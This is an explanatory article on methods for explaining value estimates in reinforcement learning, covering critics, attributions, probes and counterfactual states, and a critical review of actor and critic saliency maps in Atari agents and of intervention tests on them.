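# Explaining value estimates in reinforcement learning by input features, concepts and counterfactual states

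## What a value estimate is and how it can be explained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trying actions in an environment and receiving numerical rewards. Besides a rule for choosing actions, many agents contain a neural network that predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. This prediction is called a value estimate. In chess it evaluates the position, and in a video game it forecasts the points still to come. The estimate is a single number and the network may have millions of weights, so a person cannot tell from either why one situation scores high and another low. Explanation methods attribute the estimate to parts of the input, relate it to concepts people already use, or look for a slightly different situation in which it would change. Each method may have found only something that correlates with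 the estimate, rather than what the estimate depends on.

### States, returns and values

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. In state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a *reward* r (a number, often zero) and a new state. The agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives pixels rather than the state itself, so researchers usually use the last few frames as the state.

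The *return* from time t is the sum of the rewards from then on, each shrunk by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps the sum finite in an endless game, provided the rewards are bounded, and gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in fifteen steps and 0.84 to one that takes seventeen. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

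The environment or the policy may be random, so the same state can lead to different returns. The *state value* V(s) is the average return from s when the agent follows its policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the average return when the agent takes action a in s and follows its policy after that. The *advantage* of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it is than what the policy does in s on average. All three quantities depend on the policy, so a chess position may have a high value for a grandmaster but a low value for a beginner who will miss the winning move.

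The *critic* is the network, or the output of a shared network, that estimates these values; its estimate of V(s) is written V̂(s) here. Nobody can supply it with the true values, so it has to learn from what happens later. In Monte Carlo training the agent plays to the end of the episode, and the algorithm then moves the estimate part of the way towards the return that followed:

V̂(sₜ) ← V̂(sₜ) + η[Gₜ − V̂(sₜ)]

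where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Temporal-difference training waits for one reward only and lets the critic's own estimate for the next state stand in for the rest:

V̂(sₜ) ← V̂(sₜ) + η[rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)]

Learning an estimate from a later estimate is called bootstrapping. It avoids the noise of a long sum of random rewards, but it passes errors in later estimates back to earlier states. Many algorithms compromise by adding up a few real rewards and then using an estimate for the rest. In a neural network, all states share the same weights, so learning about one state also changes the estimates for others, including states the agent has never visited.

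### Estimate, true return and behaviour

The true expected return V(s) is a property of the environment and the policy, while the value estimate V̂(s) is a network's output. Explanations of agents often fail to distinguish these two from each other and from what the agent does in s. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separates the three as outcomes, predictions and behaviour, and illustrates the difference with a self-driving vehicle that follows road signs. Each sign shows a direction and the distance to the destination. At the first junction the sign points right and the vehicle turns right, so the direction explains its behaviour. A left turn would have led to the destination by a route of the same length, so the direction doesn't influence the outcome there. The distance doesn't affect how the vehicle steers,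 but it is the first thing someone would look at to predict the rest of the journey.

In their starker example, from tic-tac-toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero from every state. An accurate critic gives zero everywhere, and its estimate contains nothing to explain. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent's move depends on the two marks in that line, and it would lose if it ignored them.

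When the critic's value estimate is wrong, an explanation of that estimate explains a mistake. If the critic gives a lost position a high value, some property of the input produces that value, but the property is not a reason to think the position is good. Explaining the true return requires examining the rules of the game and the policy, but not necessarily the critic.

How closely an agent's behaviour follows its value estimates depends on its design. In actor-critic methods, the critic estimates value and a separate network or output, the *actor*, chooses the actions. The actor learns from advantages that the critic estimates, so errors in the critic's estimates bias the actor's updates. After training, the actor can choose actions without the critic, unless the program also searches ahead and uses value estimates to judge the positions it reaches, as strong chess and Go programs do. The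 actor's behaviour can also diverge from the critic's estimates. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an actor that continues past walls in a platform game, although the critic's estimate is highest while the agent is still touching a wall.

A Q-network has no separate actor; the agent takes the action with the highest estimated action value. Explaining a state's value still differs from explaining the agent's decision, because a feature that raises every action value by 5 raises the state's value by 5 but doesn't change which action the agent takes.

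### Attributions, concepts and counterfactual states

An *attribution* divides one output of the network, such as the value estimate for a single state, among the parts of the input or of a hidden layer to show how much each part matters. The method keeps the network fixed and changes the input one piece at a time. A gradient method takes the derivative of V̂ with respect to each input, which gives the effect of a very small change in that input while the others stay fixed. A perturbation method makes a larger change, such as blurring a patch of the screen, and records how much the output changes. The *Shapley value* of a feature is its average marginal contribution to the output over all orders in which the features could be revealed. When the input is an image, researchers often draw the attribution over it as a *saliency map*.

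Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 existing methods simulate removing features and differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to examine, and how to summarize the effects. Because a network needs a value for every input, the method must replace a removed feature with something, whether a black patch, values drawn independently of the visible features, or an average over states that share those features.

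Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure the effects of different changes. Suppose either of two keys opens a door, and a critic computes min(1, a + b), where a and b are 1 for a key the agent holds and 0 for one it lacks. The agent holds both. The gradient is zero for each key because the sum is already above the cap of 1, so a reader who saw only the gradient might conclude that the estimate does not depend on the keys. Removing one key also changes nothing. The Shapley value gives each key ½ because it averages over the two orders in which the keys can be added, and in each order the first key raises the estimate from 0 to 1 while the second adds nothing. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, also give each key ½ if the baseline is an agent without keys.

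Attributions explain a value estimate in terms of the input, which for a screen means pixels. Other methods start from a *concept*, a function of the state that a person has defined, such as the balance of material in chess. A *probe* tests whether a concept is available inside the network. The researcher records the activations h(s) of a hidden layer for many states, fits a simple model, usually of the linear form w·h(s) + b, to predict the concept's value, and checks its accuracy on states not used in the fit. A *value regression* predicts the critic's output V̂(s) from the values of a list of concepts to measure how much of the output they can account for. Both methods are easy to apply because they need only a large enough sample of play and don't change the network or the states, but this also limits what they can show. A probe can succeed for information that later layers never use,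 and when two concepts rise and fall together, a regression gives little basis for separating their contributions. To find out whether the output depends on a concept, a researcher has to alter the concept, in the state or in the activations, and rerun the network from that point.

A *counterfactual state* shows what would have had to be different for the value estimate to change. With the network held fixed, the method searches for a state s′ as close as possible to the actual state s that meets a condition on the output, for instance that V̂(s′) lie at least some amount δ below V̂(s). The result depends heavily on how closeness is measured. If it is measured only in pixels, the search may well end in an image with a faint speckle that no player would notice and no game would produce, so researchers also require s′ to look like a real frame or be a legal position. The resulting state is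 concrete enough for a player to judge at a glance, but if the search has moved an enemy, removed a bullet and altered the score, someone still has to find out which of these changes affected the estimate.

### Drivers and correlates

A *driver* of a value estimate is a property of the state that the network uses to compute the estimate. A *correlate* is a property that varies with the estimate in the data, whether or not the network uses it. The two can be hard to tell apart, as a very small game shows.

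A runner starts just before the first square of a ten-square track and moves forward one square per step, while an on-screen timer counts the steps. Moving onto the tenth square earns a reward of 1 and ends the game, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. After the runner has moved p squares, the true value is 0.9⁹⁻ᵖ, which is about 0.39 at the start and 1 just before the finish. Since the runner never pauses, the timer reading t equals p in every state that occurs. Suppose a progress critic computes 0.9⁹⁻ᵖ from the runner's position alone, while a timer critic computes 0.9⁹⁻ᵗ from the timer alone.

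Both critics give exactly the right value for every visited state. They also have the same training errors under both Monte Carlo and temporal-difference training, so the rewards give no reason to prefer one. A million more games would only add ten million more states where t = p. A regression of value on progress fits both critics perfectly. A probe for progress succeeds even on the timer critic, because any layer that carries the timer carries a number equal to progress. Averaging over visited states with the same progress doesn't hide the timer, because the timer has the same value in all of them. Anything computed from the visited states and the critics' outputs there is the same for both critics.

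Gradients do separate the two critics, since the progress critic's derivative with respect to the timer is zero and the timer critic's is nonzero. This is possible because a derivative measures the effect of changing the timer alone, and even the smallest such change is a step away from t = p. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove that, assuming the data occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible inputs, for a given classifier there is another with the same output on all the data and an almost arbitrarily different gradient explanation. In their simplest example, a bank's records contain each applicant's income and taxes, and taxes are always 0.4 times income. Adding 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the classifier's score adds zero for every applicant but greatly changes the gradient.

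The argument depends only on a classifier's outputs on the data, so it also holds for critics. A critic that computes 0.9⁹⁻ᵖ + 1,000(p − t) is a third perfect critic for the running game. Its gradient shows very large, opposite effects of progress and timer that cancel in every state the runner visits. The gradient describes this critic's computation correctly, but it mostly describes how the function behaves in a direction that training never tested, where the initial weights and the architecture affect the function more than the rewards do.

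*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes a real example, in which a policy for the game Sonic the Hedgehog relied on the on-screen timer and scoreboard, which correlated with progress through the level.

Separating the critics in practice requires an intervention. If the runner stays on square 3 and the timer is set to 8, the progress critic still gives 0.53, while the timer critic's output rises from 0.53 to 0.90. This intervention produces a state outside the visited ones, which are exactly the states with t = p. An intervention that stays within the visited states has to move the runner and the timer together, which changes both outputs equally.

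Training has never corrected the critic's output on states outside those it visited, and a network that takes in a whole screen may react to how unusual the altered frame is as much as to the timer. The true value of the new state also depends on what the timer does. If the timer is only a display, the runner still needs seven moves, the true value is still 0.53, and the timer critic is wrong. If the game stops after ten steps, a runner on square 3 with the timer at 8 cannot finish, so the true value is zero and both critics are wrong, the timer critic by more.

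## Saliency maps of the actor and the critic in Atari agents

Atari 2600 games suit saliency maps because the objects on the screen, such as balls, paddles and aliens, are easy to name. If the critic's map is bright over one object and the actor's over another, this may suggest that the agent predicts its rewards from the first and chooses its actions by the second. How strongly the maps support this conclusion depends on how their brightness is calculated.

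### Gradient maps of a dueling network

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a Q-network that computes the value of a state separately from the differences between actions. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, process the screen and feed two separate groups of layers, or streams. The value stream ends in a single number V̂(s), and the advantage stream ends in one number Â(s,a) for each action. A last step combines them:

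Q̂(s,a) = V̂(s) + [Â(s,a) − mean of Â(s,a′) over all actions a′]

Without the subtraction, adding 10 to V̂ and taking 10 from every Â would leave every Q̂ unchanged, so training on action values could not determine what V̂ represents.

The output of an ordinary Q-network combines the value of the state with the much smaller differences between actions. In one that Wang and colleagues trained on Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. A feature that changes such a state's value by 1 per cent changes the output by 0.15, nearly four times that gap. Computing the two quantities in separate streams makes it possible to produce a saliency map for each.

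For the maps, Wang and colleagues used the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of a function's outputs with respect to its inputs. They took its absolute value at each pixel of the input frames:

value map: |∂V̂(s)/∂s|

advantage map: |∂Â(s,a\*)/∂s|, where a\* is the action with the largest Â

The absolute value discards the direction in which the output would move.

Wang and colleagues published maps for two moments of Enduro, a driving game in which the player must pass other cars. When no car is in front, the value map is bright on the score display and the road, especially at the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map is nearly dark. When a car is immediately ahead, the advantage map becomes bright. Their explanation is that steering matters only when a collision is near, while a car on the horizon already affects future rewards.

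That account is sensible, but it rests on two frames, and nobody tested it by moving a car. It explains the score display less well. Points already earned are not part of the future return, so if V̂ responds to the score, the display is probably a proxy for progress through the race, like the timer in the running game.

The value shown in these maps also differs from the value of the agent's policy. Averaging the equation above over all actions cancels the bracket, so V̂(s) equals the mean of Q̂(s,a). V̂ therefore estimates the return if the agent picked its next action uniformly at random and then followed its policy. The agent actually takes the best action, which is worth more by the largest Â minus the mean Â. Wang and colleagues describe V̂ as off target by a constant, but the difference can vary between states, so it may not drop out of the gradient. The choice of action matters most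 when another car is ahead, and the advantage stream may then contain part of what a map of the policy's value should show.

Other researchers applied the same derivative to agents with a separate actor. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) shows Jacobian maps of both the value and the policy in a shooting game. The maps are bright around the monster, which the paper presents as evidence of reasonable learning. This evidence is weak because a monster is also likely to be the most conspicuous thing on the screen.

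### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found Jacobian maps of Atari agents generally poor and hard to read. They suspected that the gradient often points towards pixel changes that mean nothing in the game and would never appear in a real frame. They instead blurred the screen one small region at a time.

Let I be the current frame, reduced to 80 × 80 grey pixels, and A a copy of the whole frame under a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. A mask M, a two-dimensional Gaussian with variance 25 centred on the pixel (i, j), mixes the two:

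Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. If the mask peaks at 1, the centre comes entirely from the blurred copy, a pixel 5 away is about 61 per cent blurred, and a pixel 10 away about 14 per cent. The ball in Pong becomes a faint smudge, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as added uncertainty about where the ball is. They repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 positions on an 80 × 80 frame, and enlarged the resulting grid to the size of the screen.

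Blurring introduces fewer artificial edges than a black or grey patch would. But it doesn't change flat areas, so a wide stretch of empty background scores zero even if the value estimate depends on its being empty.

The actor produces one *logit* u for each action, a raw score that the softmax function turns into a probability proportional to eᵘ. With I′ for the blurred frame, the scores for a position are

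S_π = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

S_V = ½ [V̂(I) − V̂(I′)]²

The actor's score is half the sum of the squared changes in the logits, and the critic's is half the squared change in the value estimate. The published maps show the actor in blue and the critic in red.

The actor and the critic share one network. Four convolutional layers process the frame, and a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which carries information forward from earlier frames, turns the result into a vector h of 256 numbers. A single linear layer then computes the actor's logits and the critic's value estimate from h. If a blur changes h by Δh, the value estimate changes by w·Δh, where w holds the critic's 256 weights, and each logit changes by the dot product of Δh with its own weights. Both maps therefore depend on the same 256 changes, weighted differently. If blurring a region doesn't change h, that region has zero saliency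 in both maps. The maps can still differ completely, because blurring a region may change h in a way that affects the logits but not the value estimate.

Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, so the LSTM still held information from earlier, unblurred frames. A dark region on the map means that the current frame's view of that region added little to the outputs. The outputs may still depend heavily on information about an object there that the LSTM stored a few frames earlier.

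### The maps in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

The agents learned with the asynchronous advantage actor-critic algorithm (A3C), in which many copies of an agent play at once and update shared weights. After 40 million frames of training, they scored well above human baselines in all three games. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each and noted what stood out.

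The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent was lining up this shot, saliency lay almost entirely on its own paddle and hardly at all on the approaching ball. After the agent hit the ball, saliency moved to the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent exploited the game's fixed rules of motion. Because the ball and the opponent move predictably, they argue, the agent could play out a memorized sequence without watching either. But the agent has an LSTM, so it could instead have been using the ball's position from earlier frames. They did not report results against an opponent with different habits, which would have directly tested for overfitting.

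In Space Invaders, while the agent aimed at an alien, the actor's map highlighted that alien and the critic's map still highlighted the spot where another had recently been destroyed. After the agent fired, the critic's map also highlighted the target, shortly before the reward. Both maps tended to highlight the area above the agent's ship, which could show whether the ship had cover or a clear shot.

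The actor's and critic's maps differ most clearly in Breakout. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and strong players dig a tunnel through one side to get the ball behind the wall, where it destroys many bricks in a row. The site of the tunnel was not salient early in the game, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected it to be. The critic's map was nearly dark in one frame, but 20 frames later it was bright at the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. They describe this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters within a single frame.

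From a certain moment, blurring the left of the wall changed the critic's estimate V̂ much more than before. This does not establish that the agent had adopted a plan, because the critic may only have become sensitive to a gap that was nearly open, whatever the actor was doing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen later tested such claims in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by intervening in the games.

Greydanus and colleagues also compared agents saved every ten million training frames, showing all of them frames from games played by fully trained agents. Their most general claim is that the regions most salient to the actor are "very different from those of the critic". In Breakout, the critic's map came to favour the upper left corner, where the tunnel is, while the actor's map came to favour the ball and the paddle. The paper reports neither a measure of overlap nor a count of frames, so the claim is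 an impression from chosen examples. *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for the xaitk-saliency software library, describes a video from a later rerun of the paper's Breakout agent. In the video, the surroundings of the ball and the area above the paddle matter to both outputs, and the holes in the wall also strongly affect the critic. By this description the two maps overlap considerably, which qualifies the original claim.

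### Signs, shifts and units

Suppose the value estimate for a frame is 3.0, and blurring one alien lowers it to 2.4. The score is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. If blurring another alien raises the estimate to 3.6, the score is again 0.18. The first alien was adding to the estimate, perhaps as an easy target, and the second was reducing it, perhaps as a threat, but the map shows both in the same shade of red. This is a serious loss for a value estimate, since people usually want to know first whether something makes the prospects better or worse. Plotting V̂(I) − V̂(I′) without squaring it would have kept the sign. Squaring also exaggerates differences in size. A region that moves the estimate by 0.2 scores 0.02, so each alien, with three times the effect, looks nine times as bright.

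The actor's score has a different defect, which is that it counts changes in the logits that don't affect the policy. Space Invaders has six actions. Suppose a blur adds 0.5 to all six logits. The score is ½ × 6 × 0.5² = 0.75, but the policy is unchanged because the softmax cancels a shift common to all logits. Now suppose the six logits start equal and a blur adds 0.5 to only one. That action's probability rises from 17 to 25 per cent, but the score is just 0.125. The map would therefore show the first blurred region as six times more salient than the second, although only the second blur changes the policy. Greydanus and colleagues report that they chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper, which concerns only the maps' appearance. Subtracting the average change from each logit before squaring would solve the problem, giving the first blur a score of 0 and the second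 about 0.10. It is unknown how much of the actor saliency, shown in blue in the published maps, comes from common shifts. The policy depends only on differences between logits, so training it does not push these shifts to be small.

Even when the differences between logits change, the effect on the action probabilities can be large or negligible. With two actions, lowering the leading action's logit by 1 always gives a saliency score of 0.5. This reduces the action's probability from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent if its logit was ahead by 7, but from 62 to 38 per cent if it was ahead by 0.5, which makes the other action more likely.

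The actor's and critic's saliency scores are also in different units. Doubling every reward in a game doubles every return but leaves the best way to play unchanged. A critic trained on the doubled rewards should learn doubled estimates, so the alien that moved V̂ from 3.0 to 2.4 would move it from 6.0 to 4.8, and its score S_V would quadruple from 0.18 to 0.72. Logits have no such fixed relation to the rewards. A change in predicted points therefore can't be converted into a change in logits, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two scores is larger.

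Someone has to choose how bright to make each colour. Greydanus (2017) published the code for a Breakout figure in a notebook with the same title as the paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The code multiplies the actor's blur scores by 200 and the critic's by 100 before drawing them. For the Jacobian maps next to them, it multiplies the actor's scores by 1 and the critic's by 15. These numbers are labelled fudge factors in the code. They are harmless in a picture meant to show where each output is sensitive, but whether a frame looks more red than blue depends on the multipliers as much as on the agent.

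The notebook also shows that the actor's Jacobian map weights the gradient of each logit by the logit and sums the results, which gives the gradient of ½‖u‖², where u is the vector of logits. Adding a constant to all the logits would change this map too, without changing the policy. Some of the poor quality of the gradient maps in that comparison may therefore be due to the choice of output rather than the use of gradients.

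### Which comparisons the maps permit

Scores can be compared between regions of a single critic map. If the left of the wall scores 0.18 and the ball 0.02, blurring the left of the wall changed the value estimate more than blurring the ball did. This ranking is specific to the blur used, which affects a small bright object and a large dim one differently.

Critic maps from different moments of play are also comparable if the network and the display multiplier stay the same, because S_V is then in the same units. The objections about units therefore don't apply to the tunnel observation, which makes this kind of comparison. Comparisons across training are less reliable. Early in training an agent earns little reward, so a competent critic predicts low values. If blurring a region lowers an estimate of 0.5 by a tenth, the score is 0.00125, while the same proportional drop from an estimate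 of 5 gives 0.125. The map becomes a hundred times brighter as the agent improves, although the region's proportional effect hasn't changed.

The saliency maps of the actor and the critic can be compared only by where the saliency falls. Dividing each map by its own total makes this easier because it cancels the factor of four from doubling the rewards. In the example above, the wall has 90 per cent of the saliency both before and after the doubling. Provided that common shifts have been removed from the logits, the maps can then show that the critic's saliency is mostly on the wall and the actor's is mostly on the ball and paddle, but not that the wall matters more to the critic than to the actor. The division also makes a frame in which no region has much effect look as structured as one in which a region is decisive.

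The actor and critic maps should be expected to highlight different locations even in a perfect agent. In Breakout, a misplaced paddle requires an immediate move, whereas a half-finished tunnel can raise the expected score for hundreds of frames without affecting the next move. A difference between the maps is therefore not evidence that the critic's estimates are wrong or that they fail to influence the actor.

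### Hint pixels and a user study

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether blur saliency detects a feature that an agent is known to rely on. They added a hint to each frame by marking a strong expert agent's most probable action in a row of pixels at the top. New agents learned by supervised training to predict the expert's policy from these frames, and could do so by using the hint. Control agents had the same training, but with random values in the hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games. Saliency fell on the hint pixels for the agents with real hints, while the control agents had to rely on the game.

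This is better evidence than any of the videos because the right answer was known beforehand. The hint encoded an action and the agents were copying a policy, so the result shows that S_π can find a planted feature that drives the policy, but it does not test S_V. Greydanus and colleagues did not run the corresponding test for the critic, which would put a code for the coming return into the frame. The hint is also easy to find because it is bright, isolated and far from anything else that matters.

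They then showed 31 students two Breakout agents, one trained with real hints and one control. The students first watched videos without saliency and judged which agent had the more robust strategy. Converted from percentages, 15 chose the agent with the hints, 11 chose the control and 5 could not tell. After watching the same videos with saliency, 8 chose the agent with the hints, 18 chose the control and 5 could not tell. The students were also asked what the hinted agent mainly used. Without saliency, 21 named the ball, and with saliency, 21 named the hint pixels. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing, though many students said they changed their minds because of the dots that the map highlighted. The study again concerned how an agent chooses its actions, and it left open whether saliency helps anyone understand a value estimate.

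Greydanus and colleagues also tried to debug agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro that had failed to reach human level in training. For these agents they show only the actor's saliency map, not the critic's. The Enduro agent's saliency was on the distant mountains instead of the car it should have avoided, and they treat the mountains as a distraction. Wang and colleagues had earlier found the value stream sensitive to nearly the same part of the screen, and they interpreted this as foresight. Both interpretations may be right, since the agents and the outputs differ. But each interpretation depends on how well the agent played, and the map would have looked much the same if the other interpretation were correct.

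### Later work

These maps describe small networks from 2015 to 2018, and later research has mostly changed the method or the question. In *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021) built the maps into the agent. After some shared layers, the actor and the critic each have a branch with its own mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the branch's features. Researchers can read the masks directly, without blurring anything. In Ms. Pac-Man, the critic's mask covered the whole screen at the start of a level and shrank as the cookies disappeared and the value estimate fell. In Seaquest, the actor's mask highlighted the oxygen gauge when the submarine needed to surface. The critic's mask covered the full gauge and shrank as the oxygen ran down and the value estimate fell.

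Itaya and colleagues conclude that the agent recognized the cookies and the oxygen as the source of its score. But the number of cookies, the mask and the value estimate all decline over a level, as does the time remaining, so the examples do not establish whether the cookies affect the estimate or only correlate with it. A mask value near 1 means only that a feature passes through the mask, and the feature has no effect on the estimate if the weights after it are zero.

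A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no direct comparison of saliency maps for an actor and a critic. Value gradients are still used for other purposes. For example, *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the pixels with the largest gradients of a value function, masks the rest, and trains an image encoder with the masked images.

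*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest evidence on whether the actor and the critic need different information, though it does not use saliency maps. It gives the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, but the expected return also depends on how many parts are still to come. Garcin and colleagues then trained agents with separate actor and critic networks on Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Compared with the activations of a shared network, the actor's contained 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in, and the critic's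 contained 35 per cent more. Information about the value rose in both, by 37 per cent in the actor and 41 per cent in the critic. So the two specialize when they have separate networks, although the actor keeps plenty of information about value. In the Atari network of Greydanus and colleagues, the actor and the critic shared every layer but the last, so they could not specialize in this way before it. Like a probe, mutual information shows what information the activations contain, but not whether the network uses it.

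In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) measured saliency in Atari agents instead of judging the maps by eye. They added up the saliency on each object in a fixed set of 50 frames and tracked each object's share through training, for ten agents per algorithm. In Breakout, two Q-learning algorithms ended with about 60 per cent of saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for two actor-critic algorithms. Changing the colour of the bricks wiped out nearly all of the Q-learning agents' score during much of training but barely affected the actor-critic agents. Changing the score display or the wall above it did not affect any of the agents.

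These saliency maps are computed from the last layer that the actor and the critic share, so they don't distinguish between the two. The recolouring test doesn't either, because it measures points scored. A Q-learning agent acts on its value estimates, so it plays worse when the new colour distorts them. In an actor-critic agent, the critic's estimate could collapse when the wall is recoloured while the trained actor kept returning the ball. Detecting this would require recording V̂ before and after the change.

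## Testing saliency claims by changing the game state

Researchers can use a saliency map to form an explanation of an agent's behaviour, but not to test it. Atrey and colleagues surveyed how often researchers had tested the explanations they drew from such maps, then tested three of their own by editing the games.

"Exploratory Not Explanatory" (Atrey et al., 2020) examined 90 papers that cited the original work on one of four kinds of saliency map. Eleven of these papers made a total of 46 claims that used a map as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated a bright region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87 per cent) also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three (7 per cent) had more direct evidence. For one, researchers watched further games of Seaquest and found that the agent mostly died of suffocation, which fitted their suspicion that it had not learned to surface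 for oxygen. For the other two, researchers changed the screen. An agent for Ms. Pac-Man ignored an extra pellet placed beside its usual path, and an agent for Space Invaders kept shooting from the left after the triangular formation of ships had been flipped.

At least six of the 46 claims mention a critic, a value stream or a value function. One example is the claim that the Space Invaders critic highlights a target because it anticipates a reward. None of the six came with an experiment.

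Some claims could not be tested as they stood. One was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show that it had not. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a template:

concepts X are salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B

Applied to Breakout, the template gives the claim that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. An experimenter can measure the saliency and the behaviour, then use them to argue about the representation. The template suits an actor, but a claim about a critic needs a prediction about V̂ in place of the behaviour B, for instance that the estimate is higher when a tunnel is nearly open, wherever the tunnel is.

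### Changing pixels and changing the game

A game keeps a hidden state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and draws the screen from it. The blur from the previous section alters the picture after the game draws it, so the result may not match any possible state. Atrey and colleagues instead used *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019), a set of Atari-like games written for experiments like theirs. A researcher can pause a Toybox game, edit its state and resume play. The game draws the edited state as usual, so a moved brick still looks like a brick.

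Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention. A *distortion*, such as adding noise too faint to see, changes pixels without changing the game state or any concept a player would use. A *semantics-preserving* intervention, such as reflecting a symmetrical board, changes the game state but keeps the concepts under study. A *fat-hand* intervention changes the game state and accidentally alters those concepts.

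Whether an intervention is semantics-preserving or fat-hand depends on the claim being tested. Sliding the Breakout wall sideways keeps the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball. That change doesn't matter if the claim is about tunnels in general, but it does if the claim is about tunnels that the ball can soon reach.

The tests rely on the trained network being fixed. If it recognizes a concept in general, saliency on that concept should stay about the same under any change to the game state that preserves the concept. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency on an object as the average within a box around it. They used Jacobian maps, blur maps and object maps. Object maps record how the network's output changes when an object is painted over with the background colour. Their agents were actor-critic networks without memory, trained for 40 million iterations. The Breakout agent that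 Greydanus and colleagues studied had an LSTM, so a claim about that agent may still hold even if it fails for the agent Atrey and colleagues tested.

### The reflected tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues began with a Breakout frame in which the saliency map was bright around a tunnel. They reflected the wall from left to right, then reflected the ball and paddle as well. In neither case did the saliency pattern move to the tunnel's new position. In a second test, they slid the wall sideways in steps. Saliency on the tunnel weakened as the wall moved left and strengthened as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but saliency still did not follow the tunnel. From these images and graphs, they conclude that saliency on the tunnel depends heavily on its location.

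The reflected frames show the saliency of both the actor and the critic, but the conclusion does not separate the two. The sliding test has no separate figures for the critic. The only evidence for the critic alone is therefore three pictures of one scene. They suggest that the effect on V̂ of a blur near the tunnel depends on the tunnel's position, but they do not give V̂ for any of the three boards.

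When the tunnel moves but the saliency does not move with it, there are at least two possible explanations. The network may treat the tunnel the same way in both positions but respond differently when each is blurred, which would make the saliency map misleading. Or the network may never have learned to recognize a tunnel regardless of its position, in which case the map is accurate.

Behavioural evidence supports the second explanation, at least for one agent. Tosch and colleagues took each brick in turn and removed all the others in its column, leaving a tunnel one brick short of complete. They recorded how long a trained agent took to hit that brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have done about equally well on both sides of the board. Instead, it quickly cleared one column near the centre, was slower with the next column to the left and some bricks at the upper left, and took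 about equally long over all the rest. It sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. This agent was trained with a different algorithm (PPO) from the one Atrey and colleagues mapped, so the result may not hold for theirs.

The result also matters for critics because a tunnel on the right is worth less to an agent that cannot aim there. An accurate critic for such an agent would give the reflected board a different value, even though the rules of Breakout treat left and right alike.

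### The displayed score in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points the first time they cover each stretch of track, while avoiding five enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player. They hypothesized that the agent used the score to guide its route, which would be possible because the game is deterministic.

The researchers changed the score display in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it at similar intervals with a random number from 1 to 200, fixed it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. For each change, they averaged results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps. Rewards differed from those in the original run under all four changes, usually because the agent died early, and the agent played worse when the scores were out of order. Saliency on the score changed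 over time in nearly the same way as in the original run.

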